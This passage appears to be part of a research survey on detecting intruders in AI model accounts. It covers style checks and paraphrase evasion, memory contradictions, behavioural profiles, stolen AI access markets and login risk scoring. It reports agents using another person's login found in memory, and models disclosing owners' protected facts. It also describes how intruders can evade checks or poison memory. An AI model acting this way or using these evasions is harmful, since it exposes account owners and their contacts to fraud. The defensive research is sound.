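An intruder can disguise their own style without matching the owner's. Suppose the owner usually writes "pls fix this para thx", and the intruder uses software that turns every request into something like "Please correct this paragraph." The software hides how the intruder writes, but the message still doesn't look like the owner's. This works well for someone who wants to stay anonymous, but an account check compares messages with the owner's style, so a neutral style may fail it.

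In PromptPrint, Patel and colleagues disguised real users' prompts and tested whether their combined program, which uses both words and meaning, could still identify who wrote them. Replacing up to 30 percent of the adjectives and adverbs with synonyms made almost no difference. Replacing 20 percent of the letters with lookalikes from other alphabets reduced correct identification from 64.2 to 58.8 percent. Rewriting every prompt with a paraphrasing program reduced it to 42.9 percent.

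Paraphrasing also raised the equal error rate from 42.1 to 70.3 percent. Rewritten genuine prompts scored higher than impostor prompts only about 24 percent of the time. PromptPrint's unusually strict way of scoring impostors is part of the reason.

For takeover detection, this result mainly predicts false alarms, because the rewritten prompts came from genuine users, as they would if an owner started using software to polish their messages. The test does not show that an intruder could pass as the owner by paraphrasing. It does suggest that if the owner already uses such software, the stored profile would describe the software's style as well as the owner's, and an intruder with the same software might match it without trying.

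After paraphrasing, accuracy is still 42.9 percent, more than 400 times that of random guessing. This contradicts Patel and colleagues' conclusion that the user's fingerprint "vanishes entirely." The remaining signal is most likely the subject matter, because a paraphrase is supposed to keep the meaning and the program gives 70 percent of its weight to the component that compares meanings.

### What survives rewriting

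In PromptAnonBench, rewriting made even less difference. Pham and colleagues tested one tool that made every message more formal and put it in the active voice. A second tool replaced the names of people, organizations and projects with placeholders, and removed emoji, catchphrases and unusual capitalization. Neither meaningfully reduced the share of people the program recognized.

One reason is that the study counted a developer as recognized after one correct match, and developers had an average of 27 conversations each. To hide a developer, a rewriting tool would have had to disguise all of that developer's conversations. PromptPrint scored each prompt separately, so the two studies can find different effects even if rewriting changes the text in much the same way.

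The other likely reason is that Pham and colleagues ran these tests with embeddings from a Google model, which mostly capture what a text is about. A developer's question about a database problem is still about that problem when it is written in formal English. Removing names does not hide the topic either, since the technical details remain.

In another test, Pham and colleagues added a message to each conversation meant to make the embedding model treat it as being about a different, randomly chosen subject. This interfered with grouping conversations by author more than any other method did, as one would expect if the embeddings track topic. But it did not meaningfully reduce the share of people recognized at least once.

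In the other, software replaced words so aggressively that a language model rated over half of the developers' conversations unusable. The program still recognized about 40 to 50 percent of the developers. Some topical words may have survived, or the program may have used something other than topic, such as the structure of the conversations. Pham and colleagues did not compare the same person on different subjects and different people on the same subject, which would be needed to separate topic from wording.

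If topic explains most of the recognition, a check based on such embeddings would raise fewer false alarms on owners who polish their text. But it would miss a colleague on the same project, who would not need to imitate the owner's style. A check based on words would detect the colleague more often but would also flag more of the owner's polished messages.

### Assistants that write in the owner's voice

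In September 2026, the technology site Stuff reported on a ChatGPT feature called Writing Style, which a user had spotted on September 4. According to its description, ChatGPT can "write in your voice by referencing examples from your connected apps", meaning email, messaging and document storage. Stuff said the feature was still in testing and available only to some users.

ChatGPT's memory can draw on connected apps such as Gmail, and one of OpenAI's sample requests for these apps is to describe the user's email style. OpenAI made iCloud Mail connections available on all plans in October, according to its *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026). An intruder on a connected account may therefore be able to get a description of how the owner writes without collecting any samples.

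The security company Security Arsenal argues in *OpenAI ChatGPT Writing Style Feature and App Connectors* (2026) that a hijacked session would expose a ready-made style profile, which a criminal could use to write convincing fraudulent emails. It gives no example of this happening. The description of the feature mentions only examples from connected apps, so ChatGPT may not store a separate profile, but an intruder could still use the feature to imitate the owner while the apps are connected.

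The owner's contacts are most at risk. They would judge an email by reading it, and Gupta and Ishihara cite studies in which people failed to notice that a language model was imitating someone. Software that rejects most imitations protects the contacts only if their email service uses it.

The feature would be less useful for getting past a style check on the account itself. An intruder who asks ChatGPT to write to the owner's accountant gets an email in the owner's voice, but the request is in the intruder's own words. The intruder could use the feature to rewrite requests as well, but its examples would come from emails and documents, and an owner who writes careful emails may type very different prompts.

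## Statements that contradict what the assistant remembers

An intruder may mention a fact about their own life that contradicts what the assistant remembers about the owner. If the assistant remembers that the owner lives in Seattle and the speaker asks for a plumber near "my house in Denver", either the owner has moved or someone else is typing. Unlike writing style, a contradiction like this can be clear from a single short message, and it remains even if the message is paraphrased.

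### From a sentence to a conflict

The check first extracts claims that speakers make about themselves. "I live in Denver" gives the speaker's home city, but "I'm in Denver until Friday" gives only a current location, and the nurse in "write a cover letter for a nurse in Denver" could be anyone.

The program then retrieves the dated memory entries about the same fact and decides whether the claim agrees with the memory, updates it or conflicts with it. Suppose the memory lists Seattle as the owner's home. "I've just signed a lease in Portland" looks like an update, because people move. "I've lived in Portland all my life" is a conflict, because no recent move could make both statements true. Many messages are harder to classify. A request for a plumber in Portland, for example, could mean that the owner moved without mentioning it.

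Finally, the program weighs the conflict by how easily the fact changes. A birthplace never changes, so a conflict means that the memory is wrong, the speaker isn't being literal, or the speaker isn't the owner. People change cities and employers every few years, so an ordinary change is more likely the longer ago the assistant stored the fact. Food preferences are weak evidence because people describe them loosely. An owner who told the assistant in March that they don't eat meat may ask for a chicken recipe in June.

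### How much a conflict is worth

The likelihood ratio expresses this weight as a number. It is how many times more probable an observation is if an intruder is speaking than if the owner is. Suppose that, among people who mention a home city, 20 percent of intruders and 1 percent of owners contradict the stored one. These figures are invented for illustration. The ratio is then

P(conflict | intruder) / P(conflict | owner) = 0.20 / 0.01 = 20

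The figure for intruders is well below 100 percent because some intruders live with or near the owner, and others have read the memory. Intruders are also rare to begin with, so a ratio of 20 doesn't mean the speaker is probably an intruder.

The next table varies how often owners contradict what the assistant remembers and keeps the rate for intruders at 20 percent. All of its numbers are also illustrative.

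| Fact | Usual reason an owner contradicts it | Owners who do | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birthplace | The memory is wrong | 0.2% | 100 |
| Home city | The owner moved | 1% | 20 |
| Employer | The owner changed jobs | 2% | 10 |
| Food preference | Tastes vary from day to day | 10% | 2 |

Birthplace has the highest ratio, but few people have any reason to mention it to an assistant. The other facts also come up rarely, which limits how often the check can find a conflict. If an intruder mentioned a home city in 5 percent of conversations and contradicted the memory in 20 percent of those, the check would find a conflict in 1 percent of conversations.

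A statement that matches the assistant's memory is much weaker evidence than one that contradicts it. With the same invented figures, among people who mention a city, 80 percent of intruders and 99 percent of owners give the stored one. The ratio is 0.80 / 0.99, or about 0.8, so a matching city barely lowers the suspicion.

Two contradictions in one conversation may also be only slightly stronger evidence of a new speaker than one, because both can have the same cause. For example, an owner who moves for a new job will contradict both the stored city and the stored employer.

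### How well models detect contradictions

Researchers first worked on this problem to stop chatbots from contradicting themselves. Nie, Williamson and colleagues (2020), in *I like fish, especially dolphins*, paid people to continue existing dialogues so that the last message contradicted something the same speaker had written earlier. Their dataset, DECODE, contains 17,713 such dialogues, and three more people confirmed the contradiction in 4,121 of them. The more robust of their two methods compared the last message with each of the speaker's earlier messages separately and kept the highest score:

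score = max f(uᵢ, uₙ)

Here uₙ is the last message, uᵢ is any earlier message by the same speaker, and f is a model's estimate of the probability that the two contradict each other.

An account check could compare a new message with memory entries instead of earlier messages, but if it keeps the highest contradiction score, any entry can cause a false alarm. The ChatGPT users studied by Dash and colleagues averaged about 26 memory entries each. If a model wrongly reported a contradiction in 1 percent of comparisons, and its mistakes were independent, a harmless message compared with 26 entries would trigger an alarm 23 percent of the time. Retrieving only the entries about the same fact as the message avoids most of these comparisons.

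More recent benchmarks test contradictions spread over long histories. *Beyond a Million Tokens* (Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues, 2025) tested ten memory abilities in simulated conversations of 100,000 to 10 million tokens. Models did worst at detecting and reconciling conflicting statements, scoring between 0.00 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. They scored between 0.05 and 0.45 at replacing an old fact with a newer one. The tested models, such as GPT-4.1-nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are now old, so their absolute scores are a poor guide to how current assistants would do. The gap between the two abilities is still a bad sign for this check, which depends on detecting conflicting statements.

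*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested conflicts that the user never points out. In some of the 400 scenarios, both statements concern the same fact, as when a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for an apartment in Portland. In others, the conflict is indirect, as when a user who has settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot, driven indoors by dry heat, which suggests a move to somewhere much hotter. An intruder would probably also reveal a different life through details mentioned in passing.

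Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the ordinary models, at 55.2 percent overall, but its results depended heavily on the question. When asked directly whether the old fact was still true, it answered correctly in 92 percent of the same-fact scenarios and 69 percent of the indirect ones. When the question assumed the old fact was true, it objected in only 30 percent and 14 percent, respectively. GPT-5.4 answered the direct question correctly in 35 percent of the same-fact scenarios and 9 percent of the indirect ones. Newer models may do better, but a provider would still be wise to run a separate check that asks about conflicts directly, rather than rely on the assistant to notice them while it works on another task.

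Even the direct questions were easier than a check on a real account, because they named the fact in doubt. A real check has to find that fact among everything in the memory. Chao and colleagues studied this step in LightMem, a memory system running on the older model GPT-4o-mini. When a new statement conflicted with an old fact, LightMem's first three search results included the old fact in 60.5 percent of cases, but LightMem marked only 3.3 percent of those old facts as needing an update.

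The design of the memory system seems to matter a lot. Chao and colleagues built a prototype, CUPMem, that searches for every memory a new statement might affect and decides whether to keep each one, mark it stale, replace it or treat the current value as unknown. With the same GPT-4o-mini model, CUPMem answered about 90 percent of the direct questions correctly. The same team designed the benchmark, so an independent test could be less favorable. Every scenario contains a real conflict, so the results don't show how often these systems would report a false one.

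A system can score well on STALE without suspecting a change of speaker. It earns credit for concluding that the user now lives in Portland, and CUPMem's four options all assume that the same person is still speaking. On a stolen account, a system that handled updates perfectly would accept the intruder's city as the owner's new one.

### A login that belongs to someone else

*Whose Credential Is It?* (So, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a related mix-up in which an AI agent's memory contains another person's login. The agents carried out tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps with 99 fictional users. For each task in the main test, the researchers replaced the user's own login for one app with another user's working login. It appeared in the agent's memory as a record from the user's previous sessions, with text inviting the agent to log in with it. The only warning was that the username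 didn't match the name in the user's request.

Seven agents, including ones based on Claude Sonnet 5 and two GPT-6 models, each used the other person's login in 28 to 33 of 35 runs (80 to 94 percent) and changed something in that person's account in 4 to 15 of the runs. Few checked whose account they were in after logging in. In an earlier set of tasks, the Claude agent looked up the account's profile in 5 of 116 such runs.

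So and colleagues also tried memories worded as notes from earlier sessions, with and without the login owner's name. Agents used the wrong login in 92 of 305 runs without names and in 1 of 305 with them. Even without names, the rate was below 80 percent because these notes no longer presented the login as the user's own. The placement of the name also mattered. When a label at the end of an ordinary record named the owner, the Claude agent still used the wrong login in 28 of 35 runs, compared with 31 without the label.

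These results suggest that agents can act on a mismatch between two people when the memory clearly names one and the request names the other. They are much less reliable when they have to infer the mismatch from a username. However, So and colleagues measured which login the agents used and did not ask them whether anything looked wrong. An agent could have noticed the mismatch and still accepted the invitation to log in. So and colleagues concede that logging in was arguably just following instructions.

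The experiment also differs from a takeover because the right person was speaking and the memory was wrong. On a stolen account, an impostor is speaking, the memory is right, and the account supplies the owner's name for both. In one follow-up test that comes closer to this, So and colleagues put the user's name at the start of every record, including the one with the other person's login, so that all the names matched but one was false. An agent based on DeepSeek then used the wrong login in 32 of 35 runs, and one based on Claude did so in 30 of 35.

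### Innocent contradictions

Owners often write things that aren't true of themselves. Someone planning a career might ask, "If I were a nurse in Texas, what would I earn?" A novelist might write as a retired sea captain. A parent might type "I'm 14 and I hate algebra" to get an explanation their child can follow. People also ask questions for friends without saying so, and paste in first-person letters written by someone else. A program that assumes every "I" refers to the owner will flag all of these.

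A language model can recognize many of these cases from the surrounding conversation, but a question asked for a friend may show no sign of being for someone else. Waiting for a second conflicting statement helps with one-off questions, but not with the novelist, who may write as a sea captain for months.

A statement may also contradict the memory because the memory is out of date or because the software misunderstood the owner. Owners who never read their stored memories won't have corrected these errors. Work by Kwon (2026), which So and colleagues cite, describes how condensing old conversations can turn unverified hearsay into seemingly confident facts. If an owner once asked about a friend's diabetes and the software recorded that the owner has diabetes, the owner will contradict the memory by truthfully saying they don't have it.

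Some memory systems also keep outdated entries. LightMem often stored the old fact alongside the new one, and if memory contains both Seattle and Portland, an owner who names either city as home contradicts one of the entries. The check therefore needs the date of each entry, and the whole sequence if the owner has moved several times. Benchmarks do little to test this. According to *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026), updates span at most two sessions in the well-known memory test LongMemEval and at most three in another, PersonaMem.

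The assistant could settle many of these conflicts by asking whether the owner has moved, but an intruder can simply answer yes.

### Intruders who already know the answers

An intruder can avoid contradicting the assistant's memory by reading it first, and the model is unlikely to prevent this. *MemArena* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) simulated 50 people with personal assistants and tested whether the assistants would withhold an owner's protected facts from other people. When given the conversation that contained the fact, four of the five models disclosed it 94 to 99 percent of the time, and the smallest did so 75 percent of the time. Telling one of the models who was asking, and how close that person was to the owner, made no clear difference.

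With ordinary memory systems, the models disclosed far less, mostly because they failed to find the fact. Across all the tests, fewer than 1 percent of the answers that kept a fact private were refusals. The tests used small open models, and large commercial assistants may be more careful with strangers. On a stolen account, though, the request appears to come from the owner, who is entitled to an answer.

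Some intruders will learn personal facts about the account's owner without asking for them. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes research in which agents repeated or presupposed such facts about the user in their replies. If an intruder asks about plumbers and the assistant lists firms in Seattle, the intruder learns where the owner lives.

Knowing facts about the owner is less useful to an intruder who wants help with their own life. Someone who needs a plumber in Denver eventually has to mention Denver, although they can claim to be asking for a friend. A thief who only wants the owner's secrets can avoid contradicting those facts throughout. The reseller's customers have no reason to be careful, but a developer who only uses the account to fix code may never mention a personal fact.

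People close to the owner don't need to read the assistant's memory or be very careful to avoid contradicting it. A partner usually lives in the same city and knows where the owner was born, and a colleague has the same employer. Their mistakes are more likely to involve facts that differ between members of a household or an office, such as allergies or job titles.

### Memories written by the intruder

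Assistants with automatic memory also store what an intruder tells them. *Enabling Personalized Long-term Interactions in LLM-based Agents through Persistent Memory* (Westhäußer, Minker and Zepf, 2025) describes a system in which each new memory triggers an update of the five most closely related ones, so one statement by an intruder could alter several stored facts about the owner.

Al-Ratrout, Ravva and colleagues (2026), in *AFA*, built a voice assistant for shared homes that replaces an old memory when the speaker contradicts it, for example after a change of job. The assistant recognizes residents by voice and gives each one a separate memory, which should keep one resident's new job out of another's profile. A text assistant can't recognize voices, so if it used the same replacement rule, an intruder who mentioned Denver would change the stored city from Seattle to Denver. After that,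 the intruder would agree with the memory, and the check would flag the returning owner for contradicting it.

A provider can limit the damage by keeping old values instead of deleting them, as CUPMem does when it archives a stale memory. It could also treat a new city as provisional for a few weeks and keep comparing statements with the old one. But if the owner really has moved, the assistant would either keep suggesting plumbers in Seattle or need two versions of the memory, one for answering and one for checking.

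So et al. recommend that memory software take the owner's name from an authenticated session when it saves a record. If an intruder used a stolen session token, the software would still save their records under the owner's name. If the provider also recorded which device and login produced each memory, it could at least find and remove the intruder's additions once someone discovered the theft.

### The missing test

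There appears to be no published test of whether an assistant can detect a new speaker from statements that contradict its memories. Zhang and Ma came close when they had people falsely claim to be the assistant's owner. But the models disclosed nearly everything even without the claim, so it could hardly increase disclosure, and Zhang and Ma state that their test covers neither speaker verification nor a switch from one user to another. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an agent caught someone posing as its owner by checking the person's Discord user ID. That check would fail on a stolen account because the ID would be the owner's.

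Lasnier, Froger and colleagues (2026), in *TrustMI*, wrote 2,000 conversations in which an assistant can answer with or without relying on a user's unverifiable claim. In some of them, a detail of the user's story changes between messages. They could make six models rely on such claims more or less often by adjusting the models' internal activity. But the study measured only reliance on the claim, and an assistant can doubt a claim without suspecting that someone else is typing.

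Other researchers use sensors to detect a change of speaker. *AFA* uses the speaker's voice, and *Personalizing LLM Agent Memory Using Biometrics* (2026) proposes matching the user's biometrics before the assistant retrieves any memories, because several people may use one logged-in session.

A direct test would need long chat histories from many people. Researchers could build a memory from one person's early conversations, continue the account with someone else's messages, and count how often the check detects the change. To measure false alarms, they would also have to run the check on the first person's own later conversations. This group would have to include people who moved or changed jobs in the meantime, since they would probably cause many of the false alarms.

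## Requests and account actions that do not fit the owner

An intruder who never mentions their own life may still search old chats, change a setting or send requests the owner would never send, and a provider could look for any of these. Most of the research on how intruders behave is about stolen email accounts. Like an assistant account, an email account holds a large amount of private text that is easy to search, but it also gives the thief a list of contacts to defraud, which most assistant accounts do not.

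### What intruders do in stolen email accounts

*Handcrafted Fraud and Extortion* (Bursztein, Benko and colleagues, 2014) studied Gmail accounts that criminals had taken over by hand. In a sample of 575 accounts, the criminals spent an average of three minutes judging whether an account was worth exploiting, mostly by using Gmail's search box, and they abandoned some that weren't. "Wire transfer" accounted for 14.4 percent of their searches and "bank" for 11.9 percent, but "password" for only 0.6 percent. Bursztein and colleagues think few hijackers look for passwords because most websites don't send them by email. That reason doesn't apply to assistants, since a developer may have pasted a password into a chat along with some code.

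If the account looked promising, the criminals spent another 15 to 20 minutes looking for ways to make money from it. They usually asked the owner's contacts for an emergency loan or sent them phishing emails. On the suspected day of the takeover, the accounts sent 25 percent more emails than the day before, but to 630 percent more recipients, so a check that counted only emails would have missed most of the change.

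Some hijackers also changed settings to keep control of the conversation with their victims. In November 2012, hijackers had set up forwarding rules on 15 percent of the accounts and their own reply address on 26 percent. These habits can change quickly. Hijackers changed the recovery options in 60 percent of cases in October 2011, but in only 21 percent a year later, after Google let owners restore whatever a hijacker had altered or deleted.

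Onaolapo, Mariconti and Stringhini (2016), in *What Happens After You Are Pwnd*, set up 100 decoy Gmail accounts, filled them with old corporate emails and leaked the passwords. Over seven months, they recorded 326 separate accesses. In 224 of them, the visitor did nothing detectable after logging in. Visitors looked for valuable information in 82 and changed the password in 36, and some did both. The monitoring scripts only detected when someone opened, starred, drafted or sent an email, so a visitor who only read the subject lines counted as doing nothing. Some visitors may also have realized that the accounts were fake.

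For 20 of the accounts, the researchers leaked the password by logging in on machines infected with infostealers, the malware behind much AI account theft. Visitors to these accounts never changed a password or sent spam. New visits surged about 30 and 100 days after the leak, possibly because the original thief had sold the logins, and these visitors looked for valuables. If people who steal assistant accounts behave the same way, a provider that waits for a changed password will miss them.

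### Stolen AI access

There appears to be no comparable study of stolen assistant accounts. The most concrete evidence is a few very large bills. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes a software architect who received a $25,000 bill in April for usage he hadn't authorized, and an organization whose bill reached nearly $1 million before anyone contained the fraud. Kirk works for Okta, whose technical report adds a third case, in which an AI testing organization lost $600,000 in credits through a stolen API key, the string a program sends with each request to identify the account to charge.

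Only the $600,000 case clearly involves an API key. Neither Kirk nor Okta's technical report states what the thieves stole in the other two, but bills of that size suggest API access, which providers usually charge for by usage, while most chat subscriptions have a fixed monthly price.

The type of access affects what a provider could detect. Requests sent with an API key normally don't draw on the chat app's memory of the owner. Legitimate requests made with the key may also come from software that serves thousands of customers, in which case there is no single speaker to recognize.

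There is little evidence on chat accounts beyond the Claude case. Gizmodo's *There's a New Black Market Just for Stolen ChatGPT and Claude Logins* reports that sellers on Telegram offer bulk discounts on logins for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Cursor.

Gizmodo also lists a service called Poison Claude among the marketplaces for stolen access, but Okta's *Free tokens for sale* reports that the service's operators say they use bonus credits on Amazon cloud accounts. Poison Claude had 872 active users and sent each request through one of a pool of accounts, without showing the customer which one. A reseller could do the same with stolen chat accounts.

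One seller of newly created accounts claimed that hacked accounts get shut down sooner. This is weak evidence that providers notice takeovers, because the seller was promoting a competing product and had a history of defrauding customers.

### The signs each intruder would leave

If a reseller sold access to the account, the requests would come from many unrelated people. In one day, a teacher's account might receive a Python error, a Portuguese contract and a chapter of a physics thesis, and the requests might continue through the night until they reached the usage limit. Overlapping conversations are a better sign of reselling than varied subjects, because one person can have several interests but can't type several long conversations at once. However, an owner running several coding agents at the same time would also produce overlapping conversations. A reseller with many accounts could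 also spread customers across them so that no single account looked busy.

A thief looking for secrets might search old chats for "password" or "bank", open the memory summary, or ask the assistant to list everything it knows about the owner. Exporting the whole chat history would be faster. A thief who wanted to keep the account could change the recovery email or phone number, but one with only a session token may be unable to if the provider asks for the password first.

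Intruders who know the owner are harder to describe, because Bursztein and colleagues excluded them, along with intruders who used the victim's own device. In *My religious aunt asked why I was trying to sell her viagra* (Shay, Ion and colleagues, 2014), 30 percent of 294 survey participants said someone had accessed their email or social media account without permission. Most of the intruders, but not all, were strangers to the participants. A partner who borrows an assistant account to write one cover letter makes a request that the owner could easily have made.

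### Scoring a message against a profile

To notice a request that doesn't fit the owner, a provider needs a behavioral profile, a stored record of how the owner usually acts. Egele, Stringhini and colleagues, in *COMPA* (2013), built such profiles for Twitter and Facebook accounts. Their program, COMPA, uses seven features of a message:

- the hour of day
- the application that sent it
- its language
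- its topic, taken from hashtags
- the websites it links to
- the users it addresses
- whether the recipient belongs to the sender's local network

For each feature, COMPA counts how often each value appears in the account's past messages. It ignores accounts with fewer than ten messages.

A new message then gets a score from 0 (normal) to 1 (highly unusual) on each feature. Every message has a language, so COMPA scores language by how common it is in the account's history. A language that the owner has never used scores 1. One that is at least as common as the average for the languages the owner uses scores 0. Anything rarer scores

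1 − c / N

where c is the number of past messages in that language and N is the total number of past messages.

In an example from the paper, a user has written 12 messages in English and 9 in German, an average of 10.5 per language. A new English message scores 0 and a Russian one scores 1. A German message scores 1 − 9/21, or about 0.57, which is harsh for a language the user writes in almost half the time.

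Many messages contain no link, so COMPA scores links differently. A link to a familiar website scores 0, and a link to a new website gets a score equal to the share of past messages that had no link. The first link from someone who has never posted one therefore scores 1, while a link to a new website scores 0 if the person has put a link in every past message.

COMPA multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. If the total exceeds a threshold, the message violates the profile. A learning algorithm set the weights for Twitter using 5,236 messages that the researchers had labeled, 94 of them malicious. The sending application received the highest weight, 3.3, and topic the lowest, 0.39. Topic's low weight is discouraging for a check on assistant requests, which mainly reveal a topic. But hashtags are a crude measure of topic, and a language model could probably classify the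 topic of a request much more accurately.

### Why COMPA waits for other accounts to change

A single unusual message turned out to be weak evidence of a takeover. Egele and colleagues scored tweets from 64,368 randomly selected users, and 4 percent did not fit the user's profile. They set aside those from well-known applications, inspected the remaining 2,191 and found no malicious activity.

Another of their tests gives a rough estimate of how many malicious messages a profile catches. Of 79 tweets that linked to blacklisted websites, about 41 seem to have come from compromised accounts, and 33 of those, about 80 percent, violated the owner's profile. The sample is small, and the percentage is probably too high because the researchers looked for innocent explanations only among the tweets that had not violated a profile.

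COMPA therefore raises an alarm only when many accounts change at once. It groups tweets from the same hour if they share four consecutive words or a similar link, and then calculates what share of the group violates the senders' profiles. For a group of n tweets, that share has to exceed

max(0.1, 0.82 − 0.005n)

A group of 10 tweets needs more than 77 percent, while a group of 100 needs only 32 percent, because large groups of similar messages are already suspicious.

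Over three months in 2011, COMPA flagged 343,229 Twitter accounts by grouping similar text, and 12,382 of them (3.6 percent) were false alarms. The 3.6 percent is a share of flagged accounts, not of all owners, so it can't be compared with the false alarm rate of a style check.

A provider could use the same idea against a reseller, but it would have to group accounts differently, because customers who want help with different pieces of code won't send messages with four consecutive words in common. It could group accounts by a shared change in habits, such as a jump in volume through the same software.

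Grouping similar messages does not help detect a thief who targets a single account. In July 2011, intruders used a Fox News Twitter account to spread a false report that President Obama had been assassinated. COMPA raised no alarm because it found too few similar tweets. A direct comparison of the tweets with the account's profile showed clear deviations in every feature except language.

*Towards Detecting Compromised Accounts on Social Networks* (2017) adapts the researchers' earlier method to individual high-profile accounts. A news organization probably posts about a limited range of subjects through a few applications, so its habits should be easier to learn than a private person's habits with an assistant.

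### Unusual for this owner or risky for any owner

COMPA checks whether a link is unusual for the user and ignores whether the website is malicious. A provider could instead ignore the owner's habits and watch for actions that would cause serious harm if an intruder took them, such as exporting the whole chat history or asking for every password in past chats. This check would not flag a request for a poem in Portuguese, which may be far more unusual for the owner but is harmless.

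Risky account actions are easier to act on than unusual requests because checking for them requires no profile of the owner. The check therefore works on new accounts and for owners with unpredictable habits. It also produces far fewer alerts. If 1,000 owners each send 20 messages in a week and 4 percent of the messages violate a profile, as on Twitter, the provider gets 800 alerts. If two of those owners change their recovery email that week, a check on recovery changes produces two alerts. The owner is also likely to understand why the provider wants to confirm a new recovery email, but would be baffled by having to prove their identity after asking about gardening.

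A risky action is not good evidence of an intruder. Bursztein and colleagues found that hijackers did much the same things as ordinary users, who also search their mail, set up filters and change their passwords. A profile of the owner's past behavior adds little, because most owners have probably never exported their data. A first export would look just as unusual from an owner who wants a backup as from a thief.

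Google notified owners when someone changed their account settings, which Bursztein and colleagues describe as very effective against hijackers. It notified them of unusual activity inside the account only when it had high confidence. An assistant provider could also hold back a risky action until the owner confirms it, without first deciding who is typing.

Bursztein and colleagues also suggest comparing a session with the typical behavior of hijackers. Someone who logs in and immediately searches for "bank" and "wire transfer" looks like many past intruders, even if the owner sometimes does the same. On an assistant account, a hijacker might typically open the memory summary, search for passwords and then export the history. The provider would need many confirmed takeovers to learn such a pattern, but these are rare. Google had about nine a day per million active users.

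Some requests are risky because of what the speaker wants to do with the answer. Kirk warns that when criminals use stolen AI access for other attacks, investigators find it much harder to trace them. A provider may already block requests for malware and ban the accounts that send them. It should check for a takeover before banning an account, or it might punish the victim.

### Varied owners and silent readers

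A profile of requests works poorly for many owners because people use assistants for almost anything. Suppose a provider sorts an owner's last 100 conversations into 60 about programming, 25 about emails, 10 about recipes and 5 about health. The average is 25 per category, so under COMPA's rule programming and emails score 0, recipes score 0.90 and health scores 0.95. The owner's first question about taxes scores 1, the same as a stranger's question about taxes would.

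Broader categories would reduce these false alarms but let more intruders go undetected. If emails and cover letters both count as "writing", the partner's cover letter scores 0. A longer history also helps. Egele and colleagues found fewer false alarms on accounts with more past tweets. But the median ChatGPT user in Zaman and Hoque's sample had only 75 conversations, which is not many to cover a person's work, health, hobbies and paperwork.

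Onaolapo and colleagues propose a narrower profile of the words an owner usually searches for, with departures from it flagged. They had no search logs, so they inferred the intruders' searches by comparing the words in opened emails with the words in all the emails. "Payment" and "account" stood out. "Bitcoin" did too, but only because an earlier intruder had left drafts of blackmail messages in some accounts. The profile could also flag the owner, since people often search for things they haven't needed before. A single list of sensitive words for all owners might work better.

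Even an accurate check may come too late. Bursztein and colleagues call behavioral analysis a last resort because by the time it detects a hijacking, the hijacker has already seen the owner's data. Hijackers needed about three minutes to assess an email account by searching it, but opening an assistant's memory summary takes only seconds.

An intruder who only reads old chats sends the assistant model nothing to analyze, but the provider's servers can still record which chats the browser loads. Opening 60 old chats in ten minutes would be unusual for most owners. But a partner who opens last night's conversation on the family computer loads a single chat, as the owner might.

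## Changes of device, location and session

Every request, even one that only loads an old chat, reaches the provider's servers with a network address and a description of the browser that sent it. The provider can compare both with those from the account's earlier requests.

Many websites already check for these changes when someone logs in, using a method called risk-based authentication. The website compares the network address, browser, device and sometimes the time with those of the account's earlier logins. If they look familiar, the password is enough; otherwise, the website asks for more proof, such as a code sent by email, or blocks the login. *Pump Up Password Security!* (Wiefling, Jørgensen and colleagues, 2022) says that Google, Amazon and LinkedIn have used a scoring model of this kind and probably still do.

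### Scoring a login

The model comes from a study of LinkedIn logins. Freeman, Jain and colleagues (2016), in *Who Are You?*, start from the likelihood ratio for a login and turn it into a score that a website can calculate from its own records:

g(x) = [ ∏ₖ p(A | xₖ) · p(xₖ) / p(xₖ | u, L) ] · p(u | A) / p(u | L)

Here u is the account, A stands for an attack and L for a legitimate login. Each xₖ is one feature of the login, such as its network address or browser. The symbol ∏ means that the website calculates the fraction for each feature and multiplies the results. The terms are:

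- p(A | xₖ): the probability of an attack given this address or browser, usually estimated from lists of addresses with a history of abuse
- p(xₖ): the share of all logins on the website that have this value
- p(xₖ | u, L): the share of the owner's own past logins that have it
- p(u | A): the probability that an attack is aimed at this account, which a website can assume is equal for all accounts
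- p(u | L): the share of the website's legitimate logins that belong to this owner

Suppose an owner has logged in 18 times, 15 of them through a home internet provider and 12 with Chrome on a Windows laptop. An internet provider the owner has never used would have a share of zero, which the formula can't divide by. Freeman and colleagues therefore reserve some probability for values that have not appeared yet. If the website allows for two such values, it divides by 20 instead of 18. The home provider gets 15/20, Chrome gets 12/20, and anything new gets 1/20.

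The next table scores two logins to this account. The figures for attacks and for the whole website are invented.

| Login | Feature | Attack probability | Share of all logins | Share of owner's logins | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At home | Home internet provider | 1% | 3% | 75% | 0.0004 |
| At home | Chrome on Windows | 1% | 30% | 60% | 0.005 |
| Elsewhere | Hosting company, new | 10% | 2% | 5% | 0.04 |
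| Elsewhere | Firefox on Linux, new | 2% | 5% | 5% | 0.02 |

If this owner logs in about as often as the average user, the last fraction in the formula is about 1. The login at home then scores 0.0004 × 0.005, or 0.000002, and the other login scores 0.04 × 0.02, or 0.0008, which is 400 times as high. With a threshold of 0.0001, the website would require more proof only at the other login. The scores are not probabilities, because the formula leaves out a constant that is the same for every login.

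The share of all logins matters because a match on a rare feature is better evidence that the owner is logging in. If only 0.1 percent of the website's logins came through the owner's home provider, the first score would be 30 times lower, since few attackers would use that provider by chance.

A real system also has to consider how unfamiliar a change is. People often get a new IP address from the same internet provider, so Freeman and colleagues treat an unseen address as less suspicious if the owner has used its provider before, and more suspicious if it comes from a new country.

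The formula assumes that an attacker's address and browser do not depend on whose account is attacked. Freeman and colleagues consider this reasonable for attackers who try thousands of stolen passwords. The assumption is wrong for an intruder who copies the owner's setup or who lives in the owner's home.

### Intruders who connect from the right place

Freeman and colleagues tested the model on about 300,000 legitimate LinkedIn logins, an attack by a botnet (a network of hijacked computers), and a set of confirmed account takeovers. They set the threshold so that 10 percent of legitimate logins would require more proof. At that threshold, the best version of the model, which also learned a weight for each term, detected 95 percent of the botnet's logins and 77 percent of the takeovers. The takeovers are the harder test because those intruders had already got past LinkedIn's defenses.

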